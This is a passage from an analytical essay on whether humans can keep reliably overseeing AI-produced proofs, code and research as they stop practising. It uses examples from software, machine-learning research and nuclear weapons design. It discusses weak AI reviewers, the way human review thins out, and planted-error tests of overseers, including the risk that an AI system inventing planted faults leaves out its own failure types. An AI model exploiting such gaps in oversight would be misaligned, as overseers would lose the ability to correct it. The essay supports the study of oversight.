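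Mathematicians have not reached a general verdict. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the manuscripts include solutions to hundreds of open questions but, according to International Business Times, has not endorsed them.

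Some specialists could not read far enough to judge whether the work was correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

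These reactions resemble the way gravitational-wave physicists dismissed a fringe paper without studying it. Bad writing from an unknown author is usually a good reason to stop reading, since people who can prove hard theorems can usually explain them to other specialists. That may not be true of an AI system, which could produce a correct proof that nobody can follow. An editor who judged the proof by its writing would then wrongly dismiss it. Checking the proof in Lean could correct that mistake, but the proof would still teach mathematicians very little.

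The Information Age writer also asked ChatGPT about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The reply could be right, but a model that dismisses any claim to have solved a famous problem would give the same answer about a correct proof.

The amount of reading is a problem in itself. Suppose each family has one main result, so that about 156 have Lean proofs and 216 do not. If a specialist needs half a day to confirm that each formal statement is the right one, the first group would take her 78 working days. If she needs a week to referee each ordinary proof, the second would take more than four years.

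### A port with a million new lines

Programmers have no equivalent of Lean for most software, but they do have tests. One of the largest examples of relying on them is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not neutral, though he is unusually open about what went wrong.

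At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would write code, and at least two others would look for reasons it would fail. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. In one case they noticed that the new code would free memory that another part of the program was still using. The code had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same ones on the old and new versions. On Linux, the more than 60,000 tests included about 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code once everything passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the system was not skipping tests.

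Sumner also read the translation guide, checked whether the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies, and compared much of the code with the original himself. He cannot have read it all closely, because the change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them in 11 days would mean getting through about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night. Two copies of Claude had reviewed every line, but a large part of the code probably had no human reader before he merged it.

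The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a necessary step sat inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the step in every version of the program, but Rust drops this kind of assertion from the version that users receive. Sumner argues that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new code. That is probably true of its structure, but the similarity makes this kind of error harder to see. A Zig expert comparing the two would find the matching line and move on, whereas an experienced Rust programmer might know to distrust it.

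Another regression might have been obvious to any careful reader, because Claude had left a number in the code with a comment marking it as temporary. The number reduced how many long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests had evidently not used enough files to expose the problem.

Passing 1.4 million checks is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team had tested the last Zig version with the same suite, yet Sumner lists 128 bugs that users can still reproduce in that version and that the new one fixes. The tests could show that the port behaved like the original in the cases they covered.

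Wide use provided a further check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the port since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Simon Willison, a developer outside the company, found evidence of the port in his own copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026). Such use would quickly expose a fault in everyday tasks, but it would not quickly expose a security hole.

### A company that doubled its output

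Most programmers are writing something new, so they have no original to compare it with, as they would for a port. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

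The company's developers also reviewed the changes, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold while the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The table starts with 100 changes' worth of work and uses He and colleagues' percentages to estimate what happened to it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
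| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes had no human review. Automated review had spread from 19% of changes to 84%. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked, and the records do not show which.

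The obvious measures of quality hardly changed. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, though the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become more common, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reverts are a poor substitute for a miss rate because developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and developers discover half of them, leading to 20 reverts. If 60 are faulty and developers discover only a third, there are still 20 reverts, but undiscovered faults have doubled from 20 to 40. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes per developer grew faster than changes overall, but they could not tell whether the fixes dealt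 with old faults or new ones. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

Studies of other projects also suggest that people often review AI-written code less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers AI developers' public code on GitHub, found that a second person reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For people who run many agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by a second person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

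In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand changes or guide their review. This may help them find faults, but it can also lead them to accept faulty code if the AI system's explanation is convincing. Reviewing AI-written code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. After allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review.

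These studies come close to covering engineers like McCreary who no longer write code, but they do not measure how well such engineers judge it. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written, so many of its reviewers were probably writing little code by hand. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Fading skill could explain that increase, but so could a doubled workload. Managers, some of whom had previously written little code, increased their output more than any other group when they adopted AI. This shows that people who have mostly stopped programming can produce code again, but not that they can find the faults in it.

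### Research that its original authors judged

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for judges who knew the work as well as anyone could. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

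Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but made little progress on the questions themselves. A second attempt at one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

One question was how to raise an alarm when a certain kind of prediction model became less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "proof by example". A careful outsider could have spotted this error in logic. It took more knowledge to see that the alarm the agent recommended instead was either another team's published method or a reduced version of a second method. An interactional expert who followed the field might have recognised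 it, but Nguyen could also confirm, from his own experience in the field, that the signals the agent had tried do not work.

The other question concerned language models' personalities. The agent trained models on small collections of text that it had largely made up, and the models did not then behave harmfully. David Africa, one of the original authors, thought the training data was largely to blame, because such behaviour is "finicky to elicit". This is perhaps the best example of something a fluent outsider would have missed. She might have reported that the method was harmless. Someone who had tried to produce the behaviour, or had heard about such attempts from people who had, would know that a failed attempt is only weak evidence of that.

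AI reviewers are roughly comparable to judges who are fluent in a field but may not have practised it. The agents sent their drafts to other copies of the model and to outside reviewing tools, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors. They noticed, for instance, that the agent had picked the personality traits by hand and that its measure of them was suspect. But the reviewers mixed these serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The copies mostly recommended a weak rejection, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The practitioners' main advantage seems to have been knowing which faults were fatal.

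Kirgis and colleagues matched the two sets of criticisms afterwards, which limits this comparison. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The human authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked privately that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. Authors could instead review a mix of papers by agents and by other human teams, without knowing which were which.

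### AI-written papers in blind review

Developers have also sent AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know the papers' origin. In 2025, the AI Scientist-v2 team submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

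Kirgis and colleagues do not think these results show much about the quality of the research. Conference reviewers may have only a few hours for each paper, and in the NeurIPS experiment the second committee would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

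The blind reviewers and the original authors judged different papers, so their verdicts do not directly conflict. But the original authors had spent months on the question and days on the review. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because few people could judge them this well.

### How far outcomes can replace reading

| Work | What a check can settle | What someone must still judge |
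|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Whether each step is valid | Whether the theorem is the intended one, new and important |
| Port of an existing program | Whether it passes the old tests | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
| New software | Whether it passes new tests, and later whether it fails in use | Whether the tests are right, and faults nobody has noticed |
| Open-ended research | Whether the experiments give the same results again | Whether they were the right experiments and support the conclusion |

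Checking outcomes replaces expert reading most successfully where experts have already written down what counts as success. Mathematicians settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long ago, and Bun's developers wrote their tests before Claude translated any of the code, so practitioners had done much of the judging in advance. A new feature needs new tests, and if an AI system writes both the tests and the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

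Researchers can seldom define success so precisely beforehand. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents provided a script that reproduced every result in the agents' papers. Anyone could have run it and confirmed the numbers, but that would not have revealed that the data was too narrow or that another team had already published the method.

The remaining judgements also require different expertise in each field. A fluent outsider has a reasonable chance of telling whether a formal theorem is the one mathematicians care about. She would have more trouble noticing that an assertion behaves differently in Rust, unless a Rust programmer had warned her. In research, she may have to decide whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because someone set it up badly, and the people who can tell are often those who have made the same mistake.

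## Overseeing AI in fields where people no longer practise

The two researchers who found the fatal faults in the agents' machine-learning papers had spent months on the same questions themselves. If AI systems took over that kind of research, younger people would no longer learn it by doing it. Eventually nobody would have made the mistakes that taught the older researchers what to look for. A pessimist could turn this worry into an argument:

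1. To evaluate a field's work reliably, a person needs at least interactional expertise in it.
2. People keep that expertise only through contact with practitioners.
3. Once AI systems do all the work, the field has no human practitioners.
4. Talking with AI systems cannot take the place of talking with human practitioners.
5. Reliable human oversight of the field will therefore decay within about a generation.

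The estimate that the decay would happen "within a generation" is based on the length of a working life, since the four premises do not imply a rate. A programmer who stopped writing code in 2026 at age 40 could go on reviewing it until about 2056. After that, the remaining reviewers would have learned from people who used to write code, or from people who never had.

### Checking results instead of understanding the work

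The first premise is false for work that people can judge by its result. A town that buys an AI-designed bus timetable can count the late buses without knowing anything about scheduling. A computer can check a Lean proof that no human has read.

Checking outcomes helps much less when they come late. If an AI system designs 200 small dams a year, all with a flaw that makes them crack after 15 years, 3,000 dams will have the flaw by the time the first one cracks. Human engineers could make the same mistake, but many separate firms would be unlikely to all make it at once.

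Rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose a safety system fails in one emergency in 1,000, which is too often. The chance that it gets through n emergencies without failing is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only after about 3,000 emergencies. Most safety systems will never face that many, so a spotless record is weak evidence that the design is good enough.

Some outcomes are also irreversible. If an AI system designs an organism that spreads in the wild, people cannot recall the organism after finding that it does harm. They could release it on a small island first, but somebody would have to judge whether the island is enough like the mainland.

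In all these cases, people have to approve or reject the work before they know the result, so the first premise applies again. They also have to decide which results to count. For example, the buses could run on time because the timetable leaves out the hospital.

### Whether a practice language withers

Collins and Evans suggest the second premise, that a person's practice language would atrophy or become distorted without continual contact with the talk of people who practise. They say this idea still "needs testing philosophically and practically" and note that Goddiksen disputes it. They reason that a society can keep up its ways of speaking only by constantly using both the language and the practice, so someone who has only the language depends on others to refresh it.

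This is plausible, but it concerns a person who loses touch with a community that is still practising, whereas in the pessimist's argument the community disappears. If a practice stopped, its language might last quite well, because there would be nothing new to keep up with. But AI systems would continue the practice and change it, while the human language went on describing how people used to do the work. Reviewers in 2050 could still be fluent in the programming of 2026 and be of little use.

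Reviewers might avoid this if evaluation is a practice of its own. They could argue with each other about difficult cases, learn which faults they had missed, and develop a practice language for faults. They would then be practitioners of reviewing, and newcomers could learn from them even if nobody in the group had ever written a program.

Reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Reviewers of bus timetables would find out soon, but reviewers of dams might wait 15 years, and until then they could check their opinions only against one another's. A whole community's judgement can drift this way without anyone noticing. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of archaeologists who taught themselves to make stone tools. Their tools are good, but there are limits on how far anyone can tell whether they make them the way their ancestors did.

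Reviewers could train on old cases for a while. But if a tenth of the remaining cases stopped resembling current work each year, 35% would still be useful after ten years and 12% after twenty. New cases have to come from new outcomes, so training reviewers as specialists fails in much the same fields as checking outcomes does.

### Keeping a small group in practice

The third premise is a prediction, and people can make it false by paying some of their number to keep doing the work. The group might not have to be large. MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi interviewed a member of the American nuclear weapons staff who thought the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and 80 at most. Newcomers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. If designers work for 30 years after training, maintaining a group of 50 requires about 1.7 new designers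 a year, and so about 17 people in training at any time. Fewer than 70 people could then sustain the skill, provided nobody left early.

That figure leaves out everyone the designers depended on. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. According to MacKenzie, the technical staff numbered about 3,000 less than three years later, because turning the physics into a device took far more engineering than the physicists had expected. A small group of designers would lose access to much of this practical knowledge unless the machinists and chemists also kept working.

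Seventy people could not review everything AI systems produced in their field, though they could check samples and train other reviewers. A more serious problem is that they would be practising human methods. If AI systems came to use other methods, the group could end up like Joseph Weber, who knew his bar detectors intimately while the rest of gravitational-wave physics turned to better detectors. Their experience would still teach them how often convincing plans fail, but not the specific ways the new methods fail.

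### Learning from AI systems

An AI system that does the work is a practitioner in at least one sense, so perhaps people could learn from it. Collins depended on physicists who were willing to talk with him for decades. An AI system will answer questions at any hour, and it can describe the methods currently in use, which a retired programmer cannot. A person who spent years questioning such a system might become fluent in current AI practice.

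But she would be learning her standards from the AI system she is supposed to judge. If it wrongly treated a shortcut as safe, she would probably do the same. In a human field, newcomers hear practitioners disagree. When Collins pressed Barish about noise, for instance, he drew on the arguments of Spero, one of LIGO's own scientists.

Consulting AI systems from rival companies could restore some of that disagreement. The United States deliberately maintains two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore. Washington Monthly quotes Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies them, as saying that his best way to learn what is wrong with a Livermore project is to ask at Los Alamos. But rivals also raise false alarms. According to Washington Monthly, as the Cold War was ending, Livermore's reviewers wrongly judged the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, to be unsafe.

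AI systems may also be less independent of one another than two laboratories are, since models from rival companies all failed to account for the value of a goat. A person who learns from all of them will pick up any blind spot they share.

Researchers could test the fourth premise while there are still human practitioners for newcomers to learn from. They could teach one group of newcomers through conversation with programmers and another through conversation with AI systems, then give both groups the same faulty code. If the second group found as many faults as the first, the premise would look doubtful, at least for programming.

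### Nuclear weapons designers after testing stopped

AI has not yet left any field without human practitioners for a generation. American nuclear weapons design is a partial comparison. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and designers have since spent most of their time maintaining old weapons. They lost their most important way of checking whether their designs worked at the same time as they lost much of their practice.

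Three years into the moratorium on nuclear testing, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a long enough pause could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the weapons. The documents would survive, but the tacit knowledge that designers pass on in person would not, so anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the technology. MacKenzie and Spinardi based this argument on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff.

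Much of what the interviewees described was evaluative judgement. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict explosions, and called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual energy release came within 25% of it. They had to know which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried and failed to put this knowledge into a classified textbook. When a factory reported that a worker had nicked or scratched a component, a designer also had to decide whether the damage mattered. At Livermore, designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon.

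The historical evidence is more mixed. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American implosion bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years to build its own version, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries had to create an industry to produce the nuclear material, which explains some of the delay. Both countries' first tests succeeded, which suggests that capable people can recover lost knowledge if they have enough time and money.

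The closest evidence of what happens to judgement when practice stops comes from an earlier pause in testing, which began in 1958 and lasted three years. MacKenzie reports that older staff remembered people trusting their computer programs more as the pause went on, especially after some senior colleagues left. One recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated the effect of ageing on many of the weapons.

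Three years is too short for most of the designers to have forgotten their trade. They probably became overconfident instead, because nothing corrected them. If so, losing outcome checks can damage judgement long before the last practitioner retires, and the pessimist's estimate of a generation may be too long.

MacKenzie points out that these witnesses were not neutral, since some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a permanent test ban. Some weapons scientists also disagreed with the testimony. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes the dissent of Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who thought experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable without tests by remaking them to the original designs. But his plan would become harder to follow as those designers retired.

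About 25 years after the interviews, the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) judged peer review at the laboratories to be healthy. The committee looked for cases in which reviewers had failed to find a problem, and found no clear ones. But for the nuclear parts of a weapon, reviewers had only old test data to compare with their calculations, so a problem they missed could stay hidden indefinitely. A third laboratory, Sandia, can still test the non-nuclear parts. Comparing reviewers' verdicts on those parts with later test results would show how often reviewers miss problems.

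The committee also thought that designers were more likely than their reviewers to find a mistake, usually while redoing their calculations to prepare for the review. Some of the apparent success of peer review may therefore be due to the designers' own checking. An overseer of AI would lose that benefit unless the AI system checked its work as thoroughly before submitting it.

The committee was much more worried about design. The laboratories had not held a full design competition since 1992, and the National Academies expected the number of staff who had designed and tested nuclear weapons to reach zero "in the next decade or so". That time has nearly come, since a designer who was 30 in 1992 is now about 64. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, wrote that studies had consistently called for the country to exercise its full set of design and production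 skills. This agreement shows that many experts share the worry, but it does not measure any decline in judgement.

Judgement may also have changed during the second pause, in the opposite direction from 1958. Gusterson (2005) describes design teams so unsure of themselves that a new glue in an ageing weapon could alarm them. Designers in the first pause trusted their calculations too much, which leads to missed problems, while those in the second seem to have trusted themselves less, which may lead to false alarms. A reviewer who has lost touch with a field could make either kind of error.

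The comparison with AI has limits. Weapons designers still run experiments, write programs and talk to one another, so their practice has shrunk but not disappeared. New designs and explosion tests also stopped at the same time, so nobody can say which loss did more harm.

### Ways to keep reviewers able

The most familiar remedy comes from aviation, where American airlines must give pilots simulator practice in flying departures and arrivals by hand. But the Boeing 747 pilots Casner studied could still fly by hand fairly well with little practice, while their navigation was poor. A rule that focuses on handling the controls may therefore preserve the skill that needs the least help. Having pilots also navigate without the flight computer would be more useful. Programmers who set aside time to work by hand would likewise benefit more from tracing the causes of failures than from typing code,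 which is easier.

Scheduled work without AI reduces output less than one might expect. A programmer who produces three units of work a day with AI and one without it can produce 30 units in ten days if she uses AI throughout. If she works unaided on one of those days, she produces 28, a loss of 7%. However fast AI becomes, working unaided one day in ten can't reduce her output by more than 10%. Researchers don't know whether one day in ten is enough to maintain her skill. The Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI showed no lasting loss of skill, but they returned to unaided work entirely.

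The practice probably has to cover the whole job. Senior staff at both weapons design laboratories told the National Academies that studies on paper were not enough to maintain designers' skills. The committee recommended competitions in which teams design a weapon that will never enter service, build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. Building the prototype shows designers whether their ideas are practical. A software team could similarly write a small system by hand and run it for a few months. Unlike an afternoon of exercises, this would make the team deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

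Another remedy is to rotate people between doing the work and reviewing it. This leaves less time for review, which matters where reviewers are already scarce. Suppose 12 reviewers check 120 AI-written changes a week, of which 5% are faulty, and miss 40% of the faults. They catch 3.6 faults a week. If each reviewer spends a quarter of her time writing code, the team can check only 90 changes, and the other 30 go through unread. To still catch 3.6 faults, the team must cut its miss rate to 20%. Few employers could expect that much improvement in the first year. Rotation makes more sense as protection against a decline in skill that would otherwise continue for decades.

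A manager can test whether this oversight works by planting errors in the AI's work and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Medical journals have tested their referees this way, and airports test security screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. Planted errors also keep reviewers alert when real faults are rare. The manager has to remove any that the reviewers miss before anyone uses the work.

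If a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted faults, her measured miss rate is 30%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Her results also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If she found 14 real faults in the same work and catches 70% of all faults, there were about 20, and six remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If she is only half as likely to catch a real fault, there were about 40, and 26 remain.

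Somebody also has to invent the planted faults. At first, practitioners can do this from experience. Later, an AI system may have to, and it could leave out the kinds of fault that it fails to avoid in its own work. Companies could therefore collect real faults now, along with the work in which they occurred, while they still employ people who can explain what went wrong.

### What the law requires of overseers

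Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

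An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act does not define the necessary competence. It does not require an overseer of AI-made loan decisions to have made such decisions herself, or to keep in practice. Most of Article 14 concerns knowledge of the AI system rather than knowledge of the work. An overseer might know that a system performs badly for self-employed applicants, and how to switch it off, but be unable to tell whether its assessment of a particular baker's accounts is wrong.

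The strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. But if the same lookalikes fool both people, the figure could stay close to 20%.

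The wording is vague enough for regulators to apply a stronger test and require employers to demonstrate their overseers' competence, for instance by reporting how many planted errors the overseers find each year. An employer would then see from its own figures if its overseers were slowly getting worse, while it still had experienced people who could retrain them.
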